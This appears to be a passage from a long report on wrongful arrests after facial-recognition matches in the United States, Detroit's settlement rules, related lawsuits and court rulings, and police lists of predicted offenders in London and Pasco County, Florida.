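Bussa also handled the case of Michael Oliver, whom police arrested in July 2019 over an assault and the theft of a phone. The image used for the search came from the victim's video, which also showed that the attacker had no tattoos on his arms, while Oliver's arms were covered in them. According to the ACLU's complaint, the warrant request didn't mention this difference. Oliver spent three days in custody before a prosecutor dropped the case in mid-August.

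That was about a week before the magistrate issued the warrant for Williams, and almost five months before officers arrested him on it. If the department had checked Bussa's other face matches then, it could have prevented Williams's arrest. Oliver also sued, and the parties settled.

Porcha Woodruff's case shows that the 2019 policy wasn't enough. Craig had said he was convinced the policy would have prevented Williams's arrest. It required further review of each match and allowed searches only for serious crimes, but it didn't stop detectives from going straight from a match to a lineup. In February 2023, six officers came to arrest Woodruff for robbery and carjacking while she was getting her children ready for school (Fortune, 2023). She was eight months pregnant and spent 10 hours in jail (Insurance Journal, 2025).

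The search had returned 73 candidates, according to the ACLU's brief. The suspect in the picture wore a hat and was looking to the side, and the photograph of Woodruff was from 2019. The victim then picked her from a lineup. The detective knew no witness had described a pregnant carjacker but didn't go back to ask about it, Biometric Update reports. James White, who had succeeded Craig as chief, said the software had worked as designed and blamed the lineup. He acknowledged that putting a face match directly into a lineup could "taint" it.

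In August 2025, Judge Judith Levy dismissed Woodruff's suit against the officer who prepared the warrant, according to SAN's *Judge dismisses claim after facial recognition led to wrongful arrest*. The judge called the arrest "troubling for many reasons" but held that Woodruff's lawyer hadn't shown a lack of probable cause. The lawyer planned to appeal, according to AFRO's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police*.

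In 2026 a Kentucky judge let Alain Vizcay Osorio's suit proceed on a claim that police had relied on an uncorroborated match, but in Woodruff's case the police could also point to an eyewitness. The ACLU had asked Levy to rule that a lineup built around a face match couldn't supply probable cause, and had expected her ruling to be the first American decision on the question with a full record of evidence. Woodruff's defeat leaves people in her position with a weak claim against an individual officer, even if the police chief agrees that the method was faulty.

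### What the settlement changed

Detroit agreed to pay Williams $300,000, according to *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (White, 2024). The *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024) contains the other terms. The table compares the errors in his case with the main rules the city must now follow.

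| What went wrong | What the police must do now |
|---|---|
| A detective used a poor image to look for a shoplifter | Search only for violent crimes and first-degree home invasion, and reject unsuitable images |
| Nobody asked why only the expired licence had matched | State the age of the matched photograph, list any others of the same person, and describe the image's defects |
| Nobody in Detroit checked the match | Have a second examiner and a supervisor sign off on it |
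| The match led directly to a lineup | Have a supervisor confirm that there is independent, reliable evidence against the suspect before any lineup |
| A woman who had not seen the thief, and who knew of the match, chose the photograph in front of Bussa | Show lineups only to people who saw the suspect in person, use an officer who doesn't know which photograph is the suspect's, and never mention the face search |
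| A match and a lineup were enough for a warrant | Find further independent evidence and get written approval from two commanding officers |
| The prosecutor and magistrate read only of a "hit" | Attach the full match report to the warrant request |

The 2019 policy already limited the crimes for which police could use the technology and required extra reviews of each match. The settlement mainly adds requirements for independent evidence before a lineup and again before an arrest. By the ACLU's account, police had only a match and a lineup in each of the three cases, so these requirements would have blocked all three arrests.

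The settlement also bars police from using a photograph found by a face search in a lineup. That ban might not have helped Williams, because Bussa used Williams's current licence photograph, not the expired one the software had found. Someone who looks like the culprit will still look like him in a newer photograph, so the requirement for evidence before the lineup matters more.

Deciding what counts as independent evidence takes some judgement. The department's form has boxes for DNA, fingerprints and phone records, but also for "witness statements" and "other". A detective could tick one of the last two for a vague description that fits thousands of men, and the commanders who approve the arrest would have to notice. Still, they can judge a detective's other evidence more easily than they can decide whether two similar faces belong to the same person.

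Detectives who use the technology had to complete training within a year. The training covers how image quality affects a match and studies that found lower accuracy for people with darker skin. The face-matching experiments give little reason to expect much from training alone, but a detective like Bussa could at least learn the rules from it.

The most important term for people the police had already arrested was an audit. The department had 180 days to review every arrest or warrant that followed a face match between February 2017 and August 2023. If it found no independent evidence, it had to tell the prosecutor. Mayor told Insurance Journal (2024) that people charged after a match and a lineup often face "significant pressure to plead guilty", especially if they have a criminal record. Some may therefore have convictions that nobody has questioned. But the police carry out the audit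 themselves, and the agreement doesn't require them to publish the results or contact the people affected.

For four years, either side can ask the court to enforce the agreement. During that time the city may not weaken the new protections and must show the ACLU any changes it proposes to the two policies. Officers who break the face recognition policy can lose their jobs.

### Searches since the settlement

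Searches have fallen sharply. The figures below for 2020 come from BridgeDetroit, a local news organisation, and those for 2023 and 2024 come from the Detroit Police Department (2025). Later figures come from the department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025, 2026).

| Period | Searches | Searches that produced a possible match | Searches for Black people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 115 | 60% | All but 4 |
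| 2023 | 102 | 40 | 97 |
| 2024 | 27 | 15 | 25 |
| 2025, to 28 December | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 2026, to 5 April | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The department told BridgeDetroit that the stricter rules led to the decline. They probably contributed, but the settlement can't easily explain all of it, since it took effect only halfway through 2024. The police had already begun changing their lineup rules after Woodruff sued in August 2023, and two expensive lawsuits may have made detectives more cautious.

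Nearly everyone the police search for is Black. When a member of the Board of Police Commissioners, the civilian body that oversees the department, asked about this in April 2025, officials answered that Detroit is a majority African American city (Ziyad, 2025, *Board of Police Commissioners*). The city's makeup doesn't fully explain the figures, because even if 80% of residents were Black, a random sample of 102 would almost never include 97 Black people. But as in South Wales, population is a poor benchmark, and the department doesn't publish the ethnicity of everyone cameras record committing serious crimes.

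Almost everyone falsely matched in Detroit will be Black, because the software tends to confuse people of the same ethnicity. The settlement hasn't changed that proportion, but it has reduced the number of searches that expose Black residents to a false match, from 97 in 2023 to nine in 2025.

Only one of the nine searches in 2025 produced a lead. Stricter checking may have caused the low number, but with so few searches it could also be chance. If the 2023 rate of 39% still applied, nine searches would produce one lead or none about one time in 13.

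A police spokesperson told BridgeDetroit in 2026 that the audit of past cases was complete but couldn't immediately supply a summary. So the public doesn't know how many arrests lacked independent evidence, whether the department notified any prosecutors, or whether anyone's conviction is now in doubt.

The department reported no policy violations in 2025 or early 2026, and there is no open dispute about its compliance. Ramis Wadood, an ACLU lawyer who worked on Williams's case, told BridgeDetroit that the rules were having the intended effect, although he thinks the number of searches should be zero. BridgeDetroit mentions no new wrongful arrest in the city. But the department counts its own violations, and outsiders have trouble checking the count. The Michigan State Police can also run searches for Detroit. The department says its reports include these, but when BridgeDetroit asked the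 state police for the number, they wanted $1,000 to produce the records.

The benefits are just as hard to measure. The department has no figures on how often a face match led to an arrest or conviction, although its policy requires a yearly evaluation of how well the technology works. The sharp drop in searches may have left some violent crimes unsolved, but without those figures neither the police nor their critics can say how many.

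### What Williams got, and what others got

The settlement came nearly four and a half years after Williams's arrest. The money compensates him for the time in jail and for what followed, including post-traumatic stress disorder and daughters who cried when they saw the family portrait. His complaint also said he feared another false match because his photographs were still in the database. The published terms don't remove the photographs, but do make a match much less likely to lead to his arrest.

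Williams had also claimed racial discrimination under Michigan's civil rights law. The settlement ended that claim before any court decided whether using software with higher error rates for Black people was discriminatory. The city admitted no liability, although its top lawyer had told the police board in 2020 that it would. The agreement protects Black residents mainly by making it harder for police to act on any match. It doesn't require Detroit to test its software for racial differences in error rates or to record the ethnicity of people the software wrongly identifies.

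That protection covers more people than a payment to one man could, and it applies to the whole department rather than to a single detective. In Woodruff's suit, the judge had to decide whether one officer had violated her rights, while Williams's lawyers could negotiate over training, lineups and supervision for the whole force. Woodruff may have helped bring about the new rules, but she had won no compensation when the judge dismissed her case.

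The agreement binds Detroit, but not the other Michigan police forces that can ask the state police for a search. After June 2028, the city could propose weaker rules and the police board could approve them, and Williams's lawyers could not use the settlement to object in court.

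## Later wrongful arrests in the United States

Many American police forces outside Detroit have only their own policies on face matches. These policies typically describe a match as an investigative lead, and no court checks whether detectives follow them.

In January 2025 The Washington Post reported on 23 police departments that kept detailed records of their facial recognition searches. Fifteen of them, in 12 states, had arrested people after a match without independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies. This shows that the problem goes beyond a few badly run departments. It doesn't show how often detectives make such arrests, since one was enough to put a department on the list, and some of the people arrested may have been guilty.

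Findings from November 2026 show a similar weakness in New York, where police skipped the supervisor's check in a third of face searches. Without that check, a supervisor can't stop a bad search, though the match may still be correct.

### Robert Dillon and the "93% match"

In August 2024 a deputy arrested Robert Dillon, who catches crabs for a living in Fort Myers, Florida, for allegedly trying to lure a girl under 12 out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles away. Prosecutors dropped the charge two months later, and Dillon sued in June 2026.

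Most details of his case come from the amended complaint that the ACLU and other lawyers filed for him in July 2026. It quotes documents that are easy to check, such as the warrant and the police department's rules. Other allegations are made on "information and belief", which means the lawyers believe them but can't yet prove them. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

The man in the McDonald's approached the girl on 2 November 2023. The next morning an officer used his phone to photograph a computer screen showing the security footage. Dillon's lawyers believe that the police used these photographs for the face search instead of the video. The man's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. The restaurant's manager told the lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, that the man was a regular customer.

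O'Connell sent the pictures to other police forces. According to his notes, a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office replied on 15 December that a search had found "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. The lawyers believe the sergeant didn't warn O'Connell that this was only a lead or tell him how many other candidates there were.

The 93% score is the software's measure of how similar the two faces are, not the probability that they belong to the same man. One database available to the sheriff's office held over 38.5 million images in 2022. If, hypothetically, one in a million photographs of strangers scored 93% or higher against the picture from the restaurant, a search would return about 38 photographs of innocent people with such scores, whether or not the offender was in the database, whereas O'Connell received only one name.

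O'Connell phoned Dillon the same afternoon. Dillon says he told O'Connell that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and that he had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. According to Dillon, O'Connell answered, "I'm convinced it's you". In January another officer showed the manager six photographs. She chose Dillon's and wrote that she was "100% percent sure".

The lineup had the same flaw as those in Detroit, because the software had already selected a lookalike. The manager was a better witness than the contractor who picked out Robert Williams, since she had seen the customer in person several times. But she had been busy that night, and two months had passed. The police never showed the photographs to the girl.

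### What the warrant application left out

O'Connell did no further work on the case for six months, according to the complaint. On 31 July 2024 he applied for an arrest warrant, and a judge signed it the next day. Dillon's lawyers say that he left out several facts:

- Licence plate readers had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the time of the incident.
- The manager had described the suspect as a regular, while Dillon lived more than 300 miles away.
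- Dillon had denied the crime and described his scar.
- The pictures used for the search were poor.
- The department's own rules treated a match only as a lead.

The lack of a plate-reader sighting didn't prove Dillon innocent, because he could have come in someone else's car, but it should have made O'Connell less confident of his guilt. If O'Connell had initially thought Dillon was 50% likely to be guilty, and the readers had an 80% chance of recording Dillon's car if he was, the lack of a sighting should have lowered that estimate to about 17%. The manager's description was stronger evidence of Dillon's innocence, since few people regularly drive five hours to a McDonald's.

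In the application, O'Connell described the man the manager chose as "the same subject identified by Sergeant Walters using facial recognition technology", which made one error look like two separate pieces of evidence.

Under Jacksonville Beach's policy, face matches were "strictly investigative leads", and officers were to act on "the agency's own identity determination", not solely on the software's results. But the policy didn't explain how to make that determination. The ACLU argues that an officer could reasonably think a lineup was enough, in which case O'Connell may have followed the policy. European and British restrictions on "solely" automated decisions have a similar weakness.

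### How the police responded

Jacksonville Beach police said that warrant requests go to the State Attorney's Office and that it is "solely their decision" whether to proceed. The city told the Florida Phoenix that it doesn't comment on pending lawsuits (Waagmeester, 2026, *Law enforcement relied too heavily on AI, falsely arrested a suspect*). Prosecutors and a judge had the power to stop the arrest, but they depended on what O'Connell told them.

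The Jacksonville sheriff, T.K. Waters, whose sergeant had reported the match, said that if an officer offered a face match as probable cause, "I would probably kick you out of my office". The sheriff's office in Pinellas County, which runs the database of 38.5 million images, said that the Jacksonville Beach officer had been wrong to seek an arrest based solely on a search result. Neither statement deals with the lineup, which O'Connell could cite as additional evidence.

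These responses leave O'Connell with most of the blame, much as Elish would predict. If the allegations are true, he deserves a large share of it. But the lawyers also allege that no supervisor reviewed his application. His department promoted him to corporal in December 2024, and the lawyers allege that neither it nor the Jacksonville sheriff changed its practices after prosecutors dropped the case.

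### A second arrest for the Jacksonville sheriff

In April 2025 a man in Jacksonville paid $30,000 for a car that turned out to be stolen. The seller had shown him a fake Georgia ID, according to Atlanta Black Star. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a face search and described Jalil Richardson, who lived in North Carolina, as an "85% match". Dillon's lawyers say the office's only further step was to show the buyer a photo lineup, from which he chose Richardson.

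Police arrested Richardson in March 2026. He spent about a month in jail in North Carolina and another 50 days in Jacksonville. The San Antonio Observer's *Florida Police Used AI to Jail A Black Man* reports that his lawyer produced timesheets showing he was at work in North Carolina when the thief sold the car, and that prosecutors dropped the case. By then he had lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children.

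The sheriff's office defended its work, calling facial recognition "just one tool in a large toolbox for investigators", according to *Florida man's wrongful arrest suit* (2026). However, its investigators seem to have used very few other tools in this case. The timesheets that freed Richardson already existed when investigators applied for the warrant.

Detroit's rule would probably have prevented both Florida arrests, because it requires independent evidence before a lineup. According to the lawyers, O'Connell had no such evidence when he requested a lineup, and neither did the investigators in Richardson's case.

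### When a business makes the match

Police policies on face searches may not help when someone outside the police runs the search. In September 2023 the Peppermill Casino in Reno, Nevada, called the police because its security system had identified Jason Killinger as a man the casino had banned. Killinger showed officers his Real ID, a driving licence that meets federal security standards, but they believed the software, according to The Civil Rights Lawyer's *Wrong Woman Jailed 13 Days For Triple Fatal Crash*.

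Unlike most reviewers, the arresting officer had the person in front of him, along with an official licence that contradicted the match. He could have checked the licence with the state that issued it. According to Killinger's amended complaint, quoted in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, the officer testified in January 2026 that the arrest should never have happened, because a face match required corroboration and he had none. Such a clear admission is rare, and it came more than two years after the arrest.

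Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma, became a suspect in a Maryland bank fraud through a private investigation. A letter from the ACLU (2026) quotes a memo from the bank's investigator to a detective, which said that a response to a Crimedex alert had suggested Williams based on face recognition software. Someone then compared her arrest photographs with stills from the bank's cameras, and the memo called the result an "identification". A detective who receives such a memo may not see the candidate list or know how good the image was, and may mistake a bank employee's conclusion for independent evidence.

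### Arrests across state lines

In July 2025 US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee while she was babysitting four young children. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, wanted her because of a false face match. She spent six months in jail and is suing the city and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). CaraComp's *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026) reports that the police deny wrongdoing.

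Randal Reid's case began in a similar way. Georgia police arrested him in November 2022 on a warrant from Louisiana, a state he had never visited. The New York Times reported in 2023 that he spent six days in jail and that the detective's warrant application attributed the identification to a "credible source" without mentioning software. According to his lawyer, the Louisiana sheriff's office withdrew the warrant because of differences such as a mole on Reid's face. Reid later settled his lawsuit for $200,000.

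An identity document couldn't have helped Lipps or Reid, because it would only have confirmed that they were the people named in the warrants. The officers making such an arrest also know little about the evidence. When Dillon told the deputy at his door that he hadn't left Fort Myers in two years, the deputy replied, "This isn't our investigation, it's all Jacksonville".

The human check therefore happens mainly before the arrest, in a distant office where nobody has met the suspect. Once arrested, the suspect may wait weeks for a transfer before anyone who knows the evidence hears an alibi.

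| Person | Place of arrest | Police force that wanted the arrest | Time in custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Williams | Michigan | Detroit, Michigan | 30 hours |
| Robert Dillon | Florida | Jacksonville Beach, Florida | One night |
| Nijeer Parks | New Jersey | Woodbridge, New Jersey | 10 days |
| Randal Reid | Georgia | Jefferson Parish, Louisiana | 6 days |
| Jalil Richardson | North Carolina | Jacksonville, Florida | Nearly 3 months |
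| Angela Lipps | Tennessee | Fargo, North Dakota | 6 months |

The two longest detentions were in cases that crossed state lines, but the seriousness of the charge, bail and criminal records also affect how long people stay in jail. Compensation doesn't closely match the time spent in jail. Detroit paid Robert Williams $100,000 more than Reid received, although Reid was in jail almost five times as long.

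### How many people, and who they are

By mid-2026, the ACLU had counted 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States, but the total depends on which cases are included. The list in Dillon's complaint leaves out Killinger and Alain Vizcay Osorio, the man wrongly arrested in Kentucky, but includes Willie Lynch, a Florida man who went to trial and appealed. Prosecutors dropped the case against Dillon but not the one against Lynch, who has always said the match was false.

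Every tally of these arrests also lags by years. Maryland police had Kimberlee Williams arrested in June 2021, but her case became public only in April 2026. A wrongful arrest in St. Louis in August 2021 became public in January 2025. Some wrongful arrests that police make now may therefore not become public until the 2030s.

Seven of the ten wrongly arrested people are Black (Robert Williams, Michael Oliver, Porcha Woodruff, Trevis Williams, Reid, Richardson and Osorio), and three are white (Dillon, Lipps and Killinger). How surprising this is depends on the racial makeup of the people police search for. If half of them were Black, at least seven of ten wrongly arrested people would be Black by chance about one time in six. If a quarter were Black, this would happen about one time in 285.

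These ten people aren't a random sample. Three come from Detroit, where nearly all searches are for Black people, and cases usually become known because a lawyer or reporter takes an interest. Civil rights groups may look harder for Black victims, and poorer victims may never find a lawyer. The cases fit the concern that Black people suffer more of these errors, and the laboratory tests give a reason to expect this. To measure the difference, researchers would need the number of searches, false matches and arrests for each group, but most police forces don't publish these figures.

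The wrongful arrests of white people show that a false match can send someone to jail without any racial bias in the software. Dillon's case, much like Richardson's, involved a percentage score, a lineup and no check on where he had been. A rule requiring detectives to check alibis would have helped both men, and would help Black people most if they receive more of the false matches.

### What the Kentucky judge decided

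On 30 August 2024, a man tried to cash a fake check at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran an image from the bank's camera through face recognition software. According to *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man* (Uniting Now, 2026), the software returned an old booking photograph of Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and another man's Facebook profile. Osorio's lawsuit doesn't explain why Kilmer chose him. It alleges that Osorio and the man at the bank had little in common apart from being Black and having facial hair.

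In November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith ruled that an uncorroborated AI conclusion can't justify an arrest. ID Tech reports that Meredith also saw "good reason" to think Kilmer wouldn't have got a warrant if he had "painted a full picture" of how he reached his conclusion. Kilmer denies wrongdoing. The ruling lets the case continue but doesn't decide whether Kilmer is liable, because at this stage a judge assumes the facts alleged in the lawsuit are true.

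In this judge's view, the Constitution requires what was already a common police policy, but other courts don't have to follow the ruling. It also covers only arrests based solely on a match, and police had used a lineup in over half of the ACLU's 15 cases. Porcha Woodruff lost in court partly because a witness had picked her out. A detective who adds a badly designed lineup may therefore be safer from a lawsuit than one who holds none, even though the lineup adds little evidence of guilt.

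### Why it is hard to win in court

Kilmer also claimed qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated "clearly established" rights that a reasonable person would have known about. Once officials show they were acting within their authority, the person suing must show why immunity doesn't apply, according to an appeals court opinion reproduced in *Corrected Appendix* (2025), a filing in the US Supreme Court.

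This is a particular problem with new technology, because the first people police arrest over a false face match can't cite an earlier decision about face matches. They have to argue that older rulings on unreliable evidence already made the violation obvious. Meredith refused to grant Kilmer immunity at this stage, which may encourage other judges to do the same, but a single trial court's ruling doesn't usually make a right clearly established.

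In 2025 a federal judge in Florida denied immunity to deputies who had arrested the wrong woman on a warrant (Institute for Justice, 2025). The judge held that officers violate the Constitution if they have time to verify someone's identity but ignore visible differences between that person and the one described in the warrant. The ruling would be of limited help to Dillon, because the deputy at his door arrested the man the warrant named, and the mistake was in the warrant itself.

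A warrant usually also protects the officer who obtained it, because a judge has agreed that the evidence is sufficient. To overcome this protection, Dillon must show that O'Connell misled the judge deliberately or recklessly. The court would then correct the application, add the missing facts and ask whether it still gave probable cause. O'Connell had requested the plate reader results himself, which makes it harder for him to say that he didn't know about them.

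Suing the city instead of the officer avoids qualified immunity, but a city isn't liable just because it employs an officer who broke the law. The claimant must show that the city's policy, custom or lack of training caused the violation. *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (Burt, 2026) reports that the city's liability in Killinger's case depends on how Reno trained its officers. The officer's admission that he needed corroboration may help the city, since he evidently knows the rule now. Killinger's lawyers would have to show that he hadn't learned it before the arrest.

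People also can't challenge a face recognition search they don't know about. Police concealed their use of the software in Reid's warrant application by citing a "credible source". According to the ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)*, Cleveland police asked a judge for permission to search the home of a murder suspect named Tolbert without disclosing that face recognition had led them to him. The trial judge threw out the evidence they found there, but an appeals court reversed that ruling in September 2025 and sent the case back. Tolbert may be guilty, but he has the same interest as an innocent man in knowing how police identified him as a suspect.

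Even when defendants learn of a search, they may not be able to examine it. Lynch knew about the software before his trial, but the court didn't give him enough information to challenge it. The analyst who ran the search testified that she didn't understand how the algorithm worked.

Lawsuits take years, and people have to pay for their defence long before they receive any compensation. Killinger's case was still open in October 2026, three years after his arrest. Dillon borrowed money and pledged the title to his truck for bail, then paid a defence lawyer several thousand dollars. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) reports that another man arrested in a Jacksonville case lost $45,000. A judge ordered the authorities to erase his case from the records, but a police report remained.

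Dillon waited nearly a year for the authorities to erase his arrest, and the local sheriff's office took his mugshot off its website only after a television reporter intervened. Other websites kept it. His lawyers believe that his photographs remain in the face recognition database and that he has no way to remove them, so a future search could match him to another suspect.

### What state laws add

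At least 20 American jurisdictions, including Vermont, Boston and San Francisco, have banned police use of face recognition, according to Dillon's complaint. Others restrict it. In *The Face of Criminality*, Jones (2026) distinguishes state laws that require probable cause from those that limit searches to serious or violent crimes, and proposes that police obtain warrants for face searches.

Limiting searches to serious crimes means fewer searches and therefore fewer false matches. Such a limit would have spared someone like Killinger if it covered private systems, but not Dillon, because luring a child is a serious crime. A warrant requirement would let a judge reject a poor image before the software produced a name. But police could often get the warrant by showing that a crime had occurred and that they had a picture of the offender, and an innocent lookalike could still be the top result.

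Corroboration laws apply later, when police want to arrest the person the software found. Under a Maryland law in force since October 2024, a face match can't be the only basis for probable cause, and prosecutors must disclose the search to the defendant. Disclosure helps the defence ask for the image, the other candidates and any alibi evidence the police ignored. But if a lineup counts as the additional evidence, a corroboration rule does little to protect people like Dillon. Indiana's rule is stronger because, like Detroit's, it bars arrests based only on a match and a lineup.

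Disclosure to the defendant also comes too late to prevent an arrest. Before signing the warrant, a judge needs the same information, including the quality of the image and any evidence against the match. ID Tech reports that a legislative committee in New Jersey has advanced a bill that would limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

The Kentucky League of Cities (2025) offers police departments a model policy under which a face match doesn't establish probable cause by itself. But an officer who breaks the policy faces only internal discipline or criminal charges, so a wrongly arrested person can't use the breach to claim compensation. Osorio therefore has to prove that Kilmer violated the Constitution, even though his complaint says the department's own rules prohibited what Kilmer did.

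## Police lists of predicted offenders in London and Florida

London's Metropolitan Police and the sheriff of Pasco County, Florida, both kept lists of people they considered likely to offend. People on these lists faced months or years of police attention, and getting off a list was hard because nobody can prove that they won't commit a future crime. Requiring a human to make the final decision would have changed little, because police staff already chose the names. It mattered more whether people could find out about the lists, get off them or have them stopped.

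### How the Met scored gang members

The Met created its Gangs Violence Matrix after the 2011 London riots. The force had reason to track gangs, which it linked to 81% of the shootings that hit somebody in 2021, according to the *Review of the Metropolitan Police Service Gangs Violence Matrix* (2022) by the Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime (MOPAC).

The Metropolitan Police required "reliable intelligence from more than one source" that a person belonged to a gang before listing them. The sources could be officers, other agencies or members of the community. The force then scored each person on evidence of violence and weapons offences, and on intelligence about whether they had access to weapons, were involved in gang violence or were at risk from it. The score put the person in a red, amber or green band, with red for the most dangerous or most at risk.

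The score only ranked people whom officers had already decided were in a gang, so it couldn't correct a mistake about membership. Computer Weekly's *ICO finds Metropolitan Police's Gangs Matrix seriously breaches data protection laws* reports that Amnesty International found that 40% of the people listed had a score of zero and 75% had been victims of violence. A zero didn't prove that a listing was wrong, because the police also wanted to record gang members who hadn't yet been drawn into violence. But it is hard to see why a tool for identifying "the most harmful gang members" needed to include so many people who scored zero.

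### How Pasco County chose its "prolific offenders"

In 2011, Chris Nocco became sheriff of Pasco County, Florida, which has about 500,000 residents, and promised to stop crime before it happened. *Targeted*, a Tampa Bay Times investigation (McGrory and Bedi, 2020), describes how his office scored people. They received points for being arrested, even if prosecutors dropped the charge, and for merely being a suspect. Their score rose further if they missed a court date, violated probation or appeared in five or more police reports, even as a victim or witness.

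These sums, simple enough to do by hand, produced a pool of about 1,800 people at a time, according to *Petition for Writ of Mandamus* (2022), in which the civil rights group CAIR Florida asked a court to order the release of the sheriff's records. Analysts then reviewed the pool and picked 100 people. With commanders, they also chose a "Top 5" of supposed key players in criminal networks. The office's manual gave no criteria for choosing them.

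Rio Wojtecki, who was 15, became a Top 5 target almost a year after his only arrest, for sneaking into carports with a friend and stealing motorised bicycles. The sheriff's office cited his "criminal network and associations" and said he was in a gang, which he and his mother denied. It would not explain further. What an analyst believed about his friends may have mattered much more than the formula in his case.

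Arrest counts partly measure what officers decided to do, and the analysts then made choices of their own, although Nocco's office said that objective data would reduce bias. The formula's simplicity should have made it easier to challenge than the self-learning systems that the EU's highest court ruled out for screening air passengers. But few people could have challenged it before reporters examined the manual, and even the manual didn't give the size of every adjustment.

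### What being listed led to

Pasco deputies made more than 12,500 checks on targets between September 2015 and the newspaper's investigation in 2020. They went to Rio's home at least 21 times in about four months, although he already had a probation officer. They also looked for him at his gym and at the car dealership where his mother worked.

If families didn't cooperate, deputies looked for minor violations, and they fined one mother $2,500 for keeping five chickens. Reason's *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program To Settle Lawsuit* (2024) reports that Darlene Deegan, whose son was on the list, received three years of visits and $3,000 in fines. Robert Jones refused to make his teenage son and a friend come out of the house after deputies saw the friend smoking. "So we arrested the dad," a former corporal, Royce Rodgers, told McGrory and Bedi. Prosecutors dropped the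 charges, but further arrests followed and Jones moved his family out of the county.

Two of the 21 families the reporters interviewed had no complaints about the visits and appreciated the help with their children. The sheriff's office pointed to a fall in burglaries and thefts, but property crime fell by a similar amount in the seven largest police jurisdictions nearby, and violent crime rose only in Pasco.

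In London the consequences were often less visible because they could come from other organisations. The Met shared names with councils, schools, housing providers, the benefits department and the Home Office. According to Liberty's *Met to overhaul 'racist' Gangs Matrix after landmark legal challenge* (2022), this put people at risk of eviction, exclusion from school, loss of benefits and deportation. The Met says it shared information so that people could get mentoring, education or a new home away from a gang. A housing officer could use the same entry to evict someone or to help them move.

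The Met also argued that the list saved lives. Among 7,000 people on the list, convictions, cautions and warnings rose before the police added them, dropped sharply afterwards and kept falling after the police removed them. But the police tend to list people whose offending is at its worst, so some decline was likely anyway. Roughly a third of the people on the list were in custody, where they had fewer chances to offend. To separate these effects from those of the list, researchers would need to compare listed people with similar people whom the police had left off.

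### What review changed in London

After a critical review in 2018, the mayor's office told the Met to reconsider everyone in the green band. MOPAC's *Review of the Metropolitan Police Service Gangs Violence Matrix* (2021) reports that officers had removed 488 of these people by summer 2019 because no current information linked them to a gang. Officers kept many others on the list after finding new evidence of gang membership. Local commands then had to review their lists every quarter, and auditors checked each month who had opened the records.

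This was a more thorough human check than most police software receives, and it made the list much smaller. The figures below come from MOPAC's 2022 review, and some of the counts were calculated from its percentages.

| | September 2018 | October 2021 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on the list | 3,230 | 2,012 | −38% |
| Black people | about 2,580 (80%) | about 1,610 (80%) | −38% |
| People rated green | about 2,090 (65%) | about 1,320 (65%) | −37% |
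| Under-18s | 445 (14%) | 154 (8%) | −65% |

About 970 fewer Black people were on the list, which is a real benefit, but the racial imbalance stayed the same. As with false face matches, removing the same share of each group doesn't change the ratio between them.

The share of children fell, partly because the mayor's office had asked the Met to pay particular attention to them and partly because they turned 18. The Met could tell officers to review every child's entry closely, but it could hardly tell them to remove people for being Black. To change the ethnic balance, it would have had to change whom officers considered a gang member. Black people made up about 70% of the additions from June 2018 to the end of 2021, too many for the overall figure to shift.

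Differences in offending explain part of the imbalance. In 2021 Black people made up 22% of Londoners under 25 but 76% of the people that age on the list. They also made up 69% of those the police took action against for personal robbery. MOPAC tried to separate the effect of race from that of offending with a statistical model that included people's offending histories, age and sex. Having been a robbery suspect made inclusion 4.8 times more likely, and being Black still made it 1.9 times more likely.

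That last figure could overstate or understate bias. The model explained only about 30% of the variation in who was listed, so genuine gang intelligence that it left out might account for some of the gap. But police decide who counts as a robbery suspect, and if they suspect Black people too readily, a model that treats those suspicions as fact will underestimate the bias.

Local police practice also affected how many people were listed. Islington's list grew from an average of about 70 people in 2013 to 185 in 2021, while the list for London as a whole shrank. Islington and neighbouring Camden accounted for 58% of all additions in the year to May 2020, and their additions fell by 83% the following year. The pandemic may explain some of that drop, but gang membership is unlikely to have changed so quickly.

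### Why Pasco's deputies didn't correct the list

In Pasco, deputies met the target in person at every visit and could see how they were living. They acknowledged more than once that Rio was staying out of trouble, but told him they had to keep checking because he was a target. Dalanea Taylor had been out of prison for nine months without another arrest when deputies said they would monitor her for a "couple of years".

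These deputies had plenty of information but little authority to act on it. Former officers told McGrory and Bedi that supervisors counted each squad's checks and that deputies who made too few could lose their assignments. Rodgers said a supervisor threatened to demote him when he raised concerns. He was suing the sheriff's office over its treatment of critics, and the office denied his claims.

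The visits could also raise the scores, because they could lead to arrests, and the formula added points for each arrest whatever became of the charge. In FOX 13's *Pasco Sheriff's Office settles lawsuit over controversial data-driven policing program*, Jones said that deputies came to his home hundreds of times in a year and arrested his son 16 times. The feedback loop that can skew a neighbourhood's crime records could therefore form around a single family.

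### Finding out

Pasco's targets usually knew that the police were watching them, because deputies kept knocking on their doors. In 2021 the sheriff's office also sent letters to people on the list. But people who know they are listed can only challenge the listing effectively if the police also tell them the reasons for it. Rio's mother could answer secret intelligence that her son was in a gang only by saying that it was wrong.

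In London, people often couldn't find out whether they were on the Matrix. Awate Suleiman, a musician, had been arrested repeatedly, but the charges were dropped or he was acquitted. He suspected he was on the Matrix and asked the Met in 2019. According to The Canary, the Met replied in December 2021, after he had threatened legal action, that he wasn't on it. By then he had suffered severe anxiety about the list for years.

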